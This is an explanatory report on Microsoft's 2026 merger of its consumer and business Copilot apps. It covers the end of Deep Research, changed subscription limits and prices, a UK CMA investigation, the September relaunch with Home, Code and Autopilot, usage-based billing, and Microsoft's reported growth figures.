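In practice, many people had much longer, because Microsoft was still moving accounts in the autumn. But the company did not publish a date for each account, so users could not know whether they had five days or two months. To be safe, they had to save everything by 18 August.

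Microsoft also announced this where many users would not look. Thurrott, Windows Central and GeekWire all attributed the announcements to its support pages, and none mentioned an email or a general in-app warning. The only in-app notice Microsoft described was for guests who opened a group chat through an invitation. Microsoft did not mention any of the three features in its August notice to administrators, although TechRepublic thought administrators might need to check whether staff relied on them.

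Microsoft told users on its main support page that they did not need to prepare. Its advice to download other people's pictures from group chats came much further down, so even people who found the page could have missed it.

Five days was too short for content that Microsoft could not or would not move. The 27 days for Podcasts were more reasonable, but for part of that time people could listen to their recordings but not save them. Microsoft knew which accounts had podcasts in their libraries, so it could have written to those people when it added the download option.

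## Deep Research and the features that now need a subscription

Microsoft ended Deep Research on 18 August 2026, the same day as Podcasts, but kept a similar tool, Researcher, for Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers. Consumers who had used Deep Research for free or with a cheaper subscription had to upgrade to keep making long research reports in Copilot.

### From a question to a cited report

Deep Research was a mode in the consumer app. The user typed a question and picked the mode from a button beside the text box. One sample question in Microsoft's *Conversation modes* comes from a family of four who are planning to move for remote work and want to compare the cost of living, taxes, healthcare and schools in North Carolina, Colorado and Oregon.

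Copilot then worked on the question for up to ten minutes. It searched the web, read what it found and used that to decide what to look up next. For the family, it might have started with tax rates in each state and gone on to schools in particular towns. It showed its reasoning along the way and finished with a report that cited its sources.

In Office Watch's *Copilot Deep Research Tested*, a typical report on a holiday destination ran to more than 20 pages. A "See my thinking" link near the end opened a list of the sites Copilot had visited. Users could download the report as a Word or PDF file, or turn it into a podcast.

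Every report in Office Watch's tests contained minor factual errors, though readers could use the references to check them. The Word files also set off a warning about unreadable content before opening normally. Office Watch advised people to try Think Deeper first, because it gave shorter answers (8 pages instead of 27 in one comparison) and did not have the same monthly limit.

Anyone signed in to the consumer app could use Deep Research, and Tom's Guide's *Microsoft Copilot’s free Deep Research AI tool is going away* confirms that it cost nothing extra. Microsoft promised subscribers "extended usage" but did not say in its guide how many reports free users could make.

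The limits for subscribers were clearer. Personal and Family subscribers could make 15 reports a month, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Expands for Personal & Family Plans*. Premium subscribers had 25 tasks a month to divide among Deep Research, Researcher and the data agent Analyst, according to a table from the technology site Chipp.in.

Some people may have lost Deep Research before the official date. Sean Endicott tried to run it for Windows Central's *Free Copilot is turning into a demo* but could no longer turn it on. He concluded that Microsoft was already phasing it out.

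### How Researcher differs

Microsoft designed Researcher for office workers. In a 2025 notice to administrators, Microsoft described it as OpenAI's deep research model combined with Copilot's search and "orchestration", the software that coordinates the steps of a task. Researcher uses what it finds at each step to plan the next.

The main difference is that Researcher, with a work account, can search the organisation's own data as well as the web. An employee preparing to meet a client could get one report based on old emails, meeting notes and recent news about the client. Researcher can also draw on outside programs such as Salesforce, which companies use to keep customer records, according to Tech.co's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Introduces Deep Research Productivity Tools*.

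This matters less to someone at home who wants to compare schools in three states. Microsoft's *Deep Research is being retired in the Copilot app* calls Deep Research and Researcher "separate experiences" that both produce detailed reports. It does not explain whether Researcher can search a Premium subscriber's own email and files.

Researcher may also address Office Watch's complaint about length. Between September 2025 and February 2026, Microsoft planned to let business users choose a short or comprehensive report before Researcher starts, and to let them export the result to Word.

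Premium was fairly generous by business standards. When Microsoft released Researcher and Analyst to all business users with a paid seat, it allowed them 25 queries a month across the two. Premium subscribers later started with the same number of tasks for $19.99 a month instead of $30, though without access to an employer's data.

### What each plan kept and lost

The table uses US monthly prices. The earlier limits date from late 2025, and Microsoft may have changed them before August 2026.

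| Plan | Price | Deep Research before | Research reports now | Old reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Yes, with no published number | None | Not deleted, but Microsoft gives no specific way to open them |
| Personal | $9.99 | 15 a month | None | In chat history |
| Family | $12.99 | 15 a month, for the plan's owner | None | In chat history |
| Premium | $19.99 | Part of 25 shared tasks a month | Researcher, with "extensive usage" | In Researcher |

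Personal and Family subscribers lost the most relative to what they paid. Their prices stayed the same, but their plans no longer included Deep Research or any similar tool. Microsoft said in its notice that the change did not affect subscriptions, because Deep Research was only one feature within Copilot.

Notebookcheck corrected early news stories that said Microsoft would delete old Deep Research reports. Free users can probably find theirs in their chat history too, since Microsoft moved their chats to the merged app. If so, the 31 December deadline for moving old chats presumably applies to these reports. Saving the important ones as Word documents avoids the problem.

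### Free chat and the new limits

The merger also gave business-app users without a subscription access to Copilot Chat. Free users of the merged app can chat, create images and upload files "subject to available capacity and limits", in Microsoft's words.

According to GeekWire, Microsoft said some people would reach those limits sooner than they had in the old app, but did not say who or how much sooner. A free user could therefore keep every basic feature but have to stop earlier in the day.

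The last published number for free accounts covers only AI credits, which people spent on tasks such as making an image or rewriting text. In 2025 a free Microsoft account came with 15 credits a month, while the owner of a Personal or Family plan got 60, according to Office Watch's *All about AI credits in Microsoft 365*. Deep Research had a separate limit.

For subscribers, Microsoft published new limits in October 2026, using descriptions instead of numbers. They cover the $99.99 Pro plan but not free accounts.

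| Feature | Personal and Family | Premium | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Extensive | Extensive | Extensive |
| Voice and Vision | Standard | More | Highest |
| Image generation and Audio Overview | Standard | Extensive | Extensive |
| Researcher and Analyst | Not available | Extensive | Extensive |
| Cowork preview (US and Canada only) | Not available | Limited | Highest |

Microsoft does not define these words. Office Watch's *Copilot access levels for Microsoft 365 consumer plans* compares "extensive use" to the "reasonable use" clauses in supposedly unlimited internet plans, which let the provider step in if it thinks a customer is using too much.

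The wording also makes it hard to tell whether subscribers have lost anything else. Personal and Family subscribers used to have unlimited voice conversations in the Copilot app and ten minutes of Vision a day. Both are now labelled "standard". Audio Overview, which turns material in a Copilot notebook into a spoken discussion, went from "extensive" to "standard" for Family subscribers. These look like reductions, but without numbers nobody can tell how large they are.

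Only the owner of a subscription gets its AI features, so the other five people on a Premium plan cannot use Researcher. Giret (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Consumer Subscriptions Are Transitioning to Shared AI Benefits*, reported on 9 October that Microsoft plans to give AI features to all members of Family and Premium plans. Members will share one allowance, and Microsoft had not announced its size or a start date by 14 October, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 Family Copilot Sharing* (2026). Parents who share a plan with teenagers could run out before the end of the month.

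### What four reports a month cost now

Before August, someone with a free account might have used four Deep Research reports a month to choose a school or compare insurance for an ageing parent. They would have cost nothing if four was within the free limit.

This person now needs Premium to make the same number of reports in Copilot. Premium costs $19.99 a month, or $239.88 over a year, which is about $5 a report. Paying $199.99 for a year in advance lowers that to about $4.17 a report. In Britain, Premium costs £18.99 a month or £189.99 a year, according to Office Watch.

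People who already subscribe face a smaller increase. Upgrading to Premium costs Personal subscribers another $10 a month and Family subscribers another $7. Microsoft has also offered eligible subscribers 30% off their first billing period when they upgrade. The offer requires an existing subscription, so the person with the free account would not qualify.

Premium also includes Word, Excel and other programs for up to six people. The figure of $5 a report is right for someone who only wants the reports, but it overstates the cost of the research for someone who was going to buy the programs anyway.

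Pro would be a poor choice for deep research. It costs five times as much per month as Premium, yet Microsoft describes the Researcher limit the same way for both. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 Pro vs Premium* (2026) suggests that only people who regularly reach Premium's Copilot limits consider Pro.

Someone who can plan ahead could save money by subscribing for one month, making several reports, saving them in Word and then cancelling. Another option is to ask free Copilot a series of smaller questions and combine the answers, though this takes more time and may run into the free limits. Microsoft still listed a Search mode, which gave web answers with citations, after it removed Deep Research from its list of conversation modes.

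Tom's Guide recommended seven free alternatives to Deep Research outside Copilot, so free users willing to switch may not have to pay.

### The UK investigation

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is investigating an earlier change to Microsoft's Personal and Family consumer plans. It opened the case on 27 July 2026, more than two weeks before Microsoft announced the merger. The case does not involve the merger or the end of Deep Research.

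Microsoft added Copilot to its subscription plans in January 2025 and raised the price. According to Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*, existing subscribers paid the higher price only from their next renewal, which was automatic unless they changed plan or cancelled. For a limited time, they could keep the old price by switching to "Classic", the plan without Copilot.

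In Britain, Personal with Copilot costs £84.99 a year and the Classic version costs £59.99, according to The Next Web's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*. A subscriber who never noticed the cheaper plan paid £25 more a year.

The CMA is examining whether Microsoft broke consumer protection law in what it told these customers before they renewed. It is looking at whether the messages were misleading, and whether customers had the key facts about the plans and the difference in price before they had to decide.

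Microsoft had already defended its notices after British MPs raised concerns, saying that a price-rise notice dealt with the customer's current subscription and did not cover other options, according to ITPro's *Microsoft justifies 365 price increases after MP concerns*. That explains why a customer might not have learned about Classic from the notice, but it does not settle whether Microsoft had a legal duty to mention it.

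The CMA has scheduled evidence gathering for July to December 2026, and its next update is due by the end of the year. When it opened the case, it had made no finding and warned against assuming that Microsoft had broken the law.

### Whether the merger pushed consumers to pay

Free users used to get some long research reports and now get none, and Personal subscribers would have to double their monthly bill to get a similar tool. People who had used the business app without a subscription gained a free service for ordinary chat. Others may have lost some free chat use, depending on how far Microsoft tightened the limits.

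The number of people who upgraded as a result is not known. Microsoft's April count of consumer subscribers does not show how many had Premium.

Endicott thinks Microsoft meant to move free features behind a paywall. He accepts that companies often give away a basic version and charge for a better one, but argues that Microsoft should keep the basic version. He says free Copilot now feels like "a glorified demo". His other examples are the Whiteboard app, which now requires a business account, and a meeting-preparation feature in Outlook that requires a Copilot licence. Neither is part of the merger, so if he is right, Microsoft is applying the policy beyond Copilot.

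Microsoft also had a practical reason to drop Deep Research, since two tools that did nearly the same job would have been confusing in one app. Cost may have been another factor because a ten-minute search uses far more computing power than a quick answer, though Microsoft has not given this as a reason. Andreou's general explanation for the cuts, that some features weren't gaining traction, is less convincing here because Microsoft still advertises Researcher as a reason to buy Premium.

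But simplicity doesn't explain why Personal and Family subscribers were left without a research tool. Microsoft could have kept only Researcher and let them use it 15 times a month, as they could with Deep Research. Reserving Researcher for the more expensive plans was a commercial choice. Microsoft made it when it launched Premium in October 2025, ten months before the merger, when people who didn't want to pay for Premium could still use Deep Research.

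## The September 2026 relaunch and what followed

On 25 September 2026, six weeks after announcing the merger, Microsoft announced what it called "the new Copilot". This was the super app Nadella had promised in June. It added Home, Code and Autopilot to the merged app. Executives had shown the new Copilot to corporate customers two days earlier, according to *‘A new OS for work’* (Constantin, 2026).

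### How the merger prepared the relaunch

The August merger changed which app people opened, what it was called and where their old chats were. In September, Microsoft announced new tools for the merged app. It had to merge the apps first to offer these tools to home and work users without building everything twice. By then it had one app for both kinds of account, with a rebuilt desktop version.

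The September relaunch is easy to confuse with the August merger. On the day of the relaunch, Quickenden (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Copilot Home, Code and Autopilot* that the new app replaced the split between consumer and commercial Copilot. Microsoft had started ending that split in August and was still moving consumer accounts in late October, so some people could read about the new Copilot while they still had the old consumer app.

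Microsoft aimed the relaunch mainly at employers. Jared Spataro, its chief marketing officer for AI at Work, wrote the announcement, and Nadella called Copilot "a new OS for work". Bloomberg's report, which Constantin links to, described the relaunch as Microsoft abandoning the race to make a personal AI chatbot. Nadella publicly disagreed, telling investors in October that Copilot was one product for commercial and consumer users, according to a transcript in Eastmoney's *微软财报会实录* (2026). But Microsoft's release plans fit Bloomberg's account better, because most of the new tools went to organisations first.

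### Home

People start on the Home page, which shows recent activity, suggests things Copilot could help with and lets them return to unfinished work. Its main purpose is to put Chat and Cowork in one place.

Chat is for quick questions and drafts, with the user replying at each step. For whole tasks, the user describes the result they want to Cowork, such as a reply to a request for proposals or a briefing on a customer, and Cowork works through the steps and returns something finished. At launch, people still had to choose between the two. Spataro, whose text appears in *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app* (Gibson, 2026), wrote that Copilot would soon choose for them and send each request to Chat, Cowork or Code.

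Microsoft also built Word, Excel and PowerPoint into Home. If someone asks for a budget, Copilot creates an Excel workbook beside the conversation, and colleagues can edit it at the same time. The changes also appear in the regular Excel app. In Excel, people can see what Copilot or a colleague changed and why, which should make mistakes easier to find.

Microsoft announced another page, Today, for catching up on messages, meetings and tasks. It separates urgent items from those that can wait, and can draft replies or suggest changes to the user's calendar. *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* (Millward, 2026) reported that Microsoft also planned to put Today in Outlook and Teams.

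### Code

Code is for people who are not programmers. An office manager who tracks borrowed laptops in a spreadsheet could describe, in ordinary language, a small app to replace it. Copilot would decide how to build the app and write the program, and the manager could share the result with colleagues. Copilot can also make dashboards, automated workflows and small desktop widgets.

Code uses the same underlying technology as GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft expects professional programmers to keep using. Programs made with Code run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a faulty program can do.

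Finished apps can run inside the organisation's tenant on Copilot Managed Runtime, which was in public preview in September. The service checks users through Entra ID and keeps earlier versions of each app, which helps because the office manager may not know how to secure an app or undo a bad change. Someone still has to notice when the app gives wrong answers, which may be difficult for an employee who can't read its code.

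### Autopilot

Autopilot is an agent that keeps running after the user closes Copilot. The user gives it a name, a role and a goal. It can then watch a Teams channel, follow up with people who have not replied, do recurring tasks and return to a project later without a new prompt. Colleagues can mention it in Teams and Outlook as they would a person.

Autopilot differs from Cowork mainly in having a continuing job, whereas Cowork stops when it finishes a task. Autopilot therefore has its own memory, workspace and identity in the organisation's systems. Microsoft says Autopilot stays within the organisation's permissions.

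Autopilot was previously called Scout and grew out of Microsoft's experiments with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Microsoft seems to have changed more than the name, because Quickenden describes Scout as AI running on the user's own machine, whereas Autopilot runs in the cloud and can continue when the user's laptop is off.

At the launch, Andreou said that the autonomy and flexibility that make a long-running agent good also make it "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin". An employee who gives Chat a bad instruction sees a bad answer straight away, but the same instruction to Autopilot could produce several days of unwanted messages before anyone noticed.

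### What people could open by 30 September

In July, Nadella had promised the combined app by 30 September. Microsoft announced it in time but did not release all of it.

| Part | Around 30 September | Early December | Personal accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | General release | General release | Yes, including free accounts |
| Cowork | General release for organisations since June | General release for organisations | Preview for Premium and Pro subscribers in the US and Canada |
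| Home | Announced; due in Frontier "in the coming weeks" | General release unconfirmed | No known date |
| Today | Announced; private preview due in October | General release unconfirmed | No known date |
| Code | Due in Frontier at the end of the month | General release unconfirmed | Preview for Premium and Pro subscribers due by the end of 2026 |
| Autopilot | Private preview due at the end of the month | General release unconfirmed | No known date |

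At the end of September, someone with a free personal account could chat in the merged app, much as they could in August. An employee could also use Cowork if their organisation had agreed to pay for it. Code was available only to Frontier members, if at all, and only invited customers could try Autopilot.

Microsoft expected Code to become broadly available within weeks of the announcement. On 2 October, it still counted Code and Autopilot among its limited-access products, and it is unclear whether either had reached general release two months later.

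For consumers, Microsoft is continuing the pattern it set with Researcher. Premium and Pro subscribers get Cowork and are due to get Code, while Microsoft has announced neither for the free, Personal and Family plans. Spataro compared learning to build small programs with learning to write a memo, but the only consumers due to be able to build them in Copilot are those who pay at least $19.99 a month.

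### Similar apps from OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft's two main rivals were also combining their tools. OpenAI was merging ChatGPT with Codex, its coding agent, and Anthropic was bringing Cowork into its Claude app. All three companies seem to have concluded that people don't want to decide which AI product to use before they start a task.

Microsoft's job was harder in one respect because it was also joining two sign-in systems with different legal terms. Its advantage was that many employers already keep their email, files and staff accounts with Microsoft, so Copilot can work under the permissions they have set up. OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade those employers to connect an outside service.

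### Paying by usage

The new tools also changed what organisations pay for. A Copilot licence has a fixed monthly price, but with usage-based billing the organisation also buys credits for more demanding work. Cowork and some developer tools already required this in the autumn. According to Millward, who writes for the trade magazine CRN, all three new parts use this kind of billing. For Home, that presumably means Cowork and not ordinary chat.

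Microsoft also planned to make usage-based billing the default when smaller organisations, those with up to 300 seats, took out a new Copilot Business subscription. The change was due on 2 November, according to *Microsoft To Enable Usage-Based Billing By Default For Copilot Business* (Millward, 2026).

Microsoft first postponed default usage-based billing for Copilot to 1 December. On 4 November it delayed the change again, to some time between January and March 2027 (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback*). Microsoft said it had listened to feedback and wanted to give its partners, the companies that resell its software, more time to prepare. It also promised them at least 30 days to test the system before the change.

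The delay affects only the default. Organisations can already use Cowork, but only if they turn on usage-based billing.

When the default starts, it will apply to Copilot Business subscriptions bought through a partner. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1*, lists four cases: a new subscription, extra seats on an existing one, an upgrade to Copilot Business, and a move from one partner to another. A small firm that already has Copilot Business and changes nothing would keep its current arrangement. The default does not cover personal accounts or the $30 licence that larger organisations buy.

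Microsoft set a default limit of 4,000 credits per user per month, worth about $40. By its estimate, that would pay for the following work in Cowork:

- four weekly sessions each of preparing for customer meetings, sorting an inbox and reviewing sales risks
- two replies to requests for proposals
- one pitch deck

Usage charges can be large for a small firm. A company with 100 Copilot Business seats at $21 pays $2,100 a month for the licences. If every employee reached the default limit, usage would add about $4,000. Microsoft charges only for the credits people use, and most would probably stay far below the limit. The partner can lower the limit, or set it to zero to prevent usage charges.

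The default is meant to be convenient, at least for Microsoft and its partners. Until now, customers had to set up a subscription to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, before they could pay by usage. Under the new policy, Microsoft would create one automatically when a customer without one bought Copilot Business. This removes a tedious step, but a customer could become liable for extra charges without having asked for them.

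Resellers have seen both heavy and light use. Chris Regan, who runs a New Jersey reseller, told CRN that most of his customers stayed within what their licences included, but some unexpected users reached their quota a week into the month and kept asking for more. Chris Miller, of a Missouri reseller, said 80% of a customer's users could be wasting their licences and paying by usage might suit them better. His figure was a sales illustration, not a measurement, though it fits the earlier doubts about idle paid seats.

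In November Microsoft also offered usage-based billing to people who reach their limit for an AI model. They can pay to continue with that model or switch to Auto, which chooses a model for them, according to Topedia Blog's *Copilot Premium users can keep using AI models after reaching their limit* (2026). "Copilot Premium" here probably means a paid seat at work, as it does in the business app's labels, not the consumer plan Microsoft 365 Premium.

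### Figures published since August

Microsoft reported its July to September results on 28 October. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the company disclosed no new user numbers for Copilot, and Nadella gave no new total of paid seats when he discussed Copilot. The July count of over 30 million therefore appears to be the latest.

*Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) gives a new total of 470 million paid Microsoft 365 seats, up from the 450 million Microsoft reported in January. Dividing July's Copilot count by the new total gives about 6.4%, slightly below the 7% in press reports. The Copilot count is three months older than the total, so the true share in October was probably higher.

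Microsoft mostly gave growth rates instead:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Daily Copilot users | Up nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year |
| Automated tasks | Nearly doubled since July |
| Customers paying for Copilot credits by usage | Up more than 75% in a quarter |
| Customers with more than 50,000 Copilot seats | Up more than eightfold in a year |
| Microsoft 365 consumer cloud revenue | Up 17% in a year |

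The last figure comes from Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*. Growth was slower than in the previous quarter but a little better than the company had forecast.

None of these figures measures how many people use Copilot at home. Sensor Tower's and Apptopia's estimates for the consumer app stop in July, before the merger, and growth of 50% doesn't indicate the number of users without a starting figure.

The rise in daily users, which looks like the best evidence that the merger worked, may reflect a change in what Microsoft was counting after the merger. Suppose the business app had 10 million daily users and the consumer app had 5 million. If Microsoft moved all 5 million into the merged app and compared that app with the old business app, it would report 50% growth without gaining anyone. Microsoft may have avoided this by counting both groups in each quarter, but Nadella did not say how he defined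 a daily user or whether the figure included personal accounts.

The relaunch can explain very little of the growth, because Microsoft announced it five days before the quarter ended. The merger came earlier, about six weeks before the end of the quarter, but many consumer accounts had not yet moved, and little had changed for business users.

Other changes are more likely causes of some of the increases. Cowork reached general release in June, so July to September was its first full quarter, and customers have to buy credits to use it. That would explain much of the 75% rise in customers paying by usage. Microsoft was also selling E7, a more expensive licence that includes Copilot and security and management tools, and said it had millions of paid seats. A company that bought E7 for the security tools would also get Copilot seats.

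In October Volkswagen announced that it would give Copilot to more than 330,000 employees, which alone would add about 1% to July's count of paid seats. Large customers usually plan these purchases well in advance, so the new icon in August is very unlikely to have decided Volkswagen's.

Consumer revenue is also a poor test of the merger's effect. Microsoft spreads subscription income over the months it covers, so someone who upgraded to Premium in September to get Researcher would have added at most one month's payment to July to September revenue. A clearer effect might appear in the October to December results, but by then any upgrades prompted by the merger would be mixed with those from people who wanted Cowork.

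Microsoft could separate the effects better than anyone outside the company. Because it moved consumer accounts in batches, it could compare people whose accounts had moved with similar people whose accounts had not. If the first group used Copilot more often, the merger would be a likely reason. The comparison would have to leave out groups that Microsoft deliberately moved late, such as frequent users of Copilot Health.
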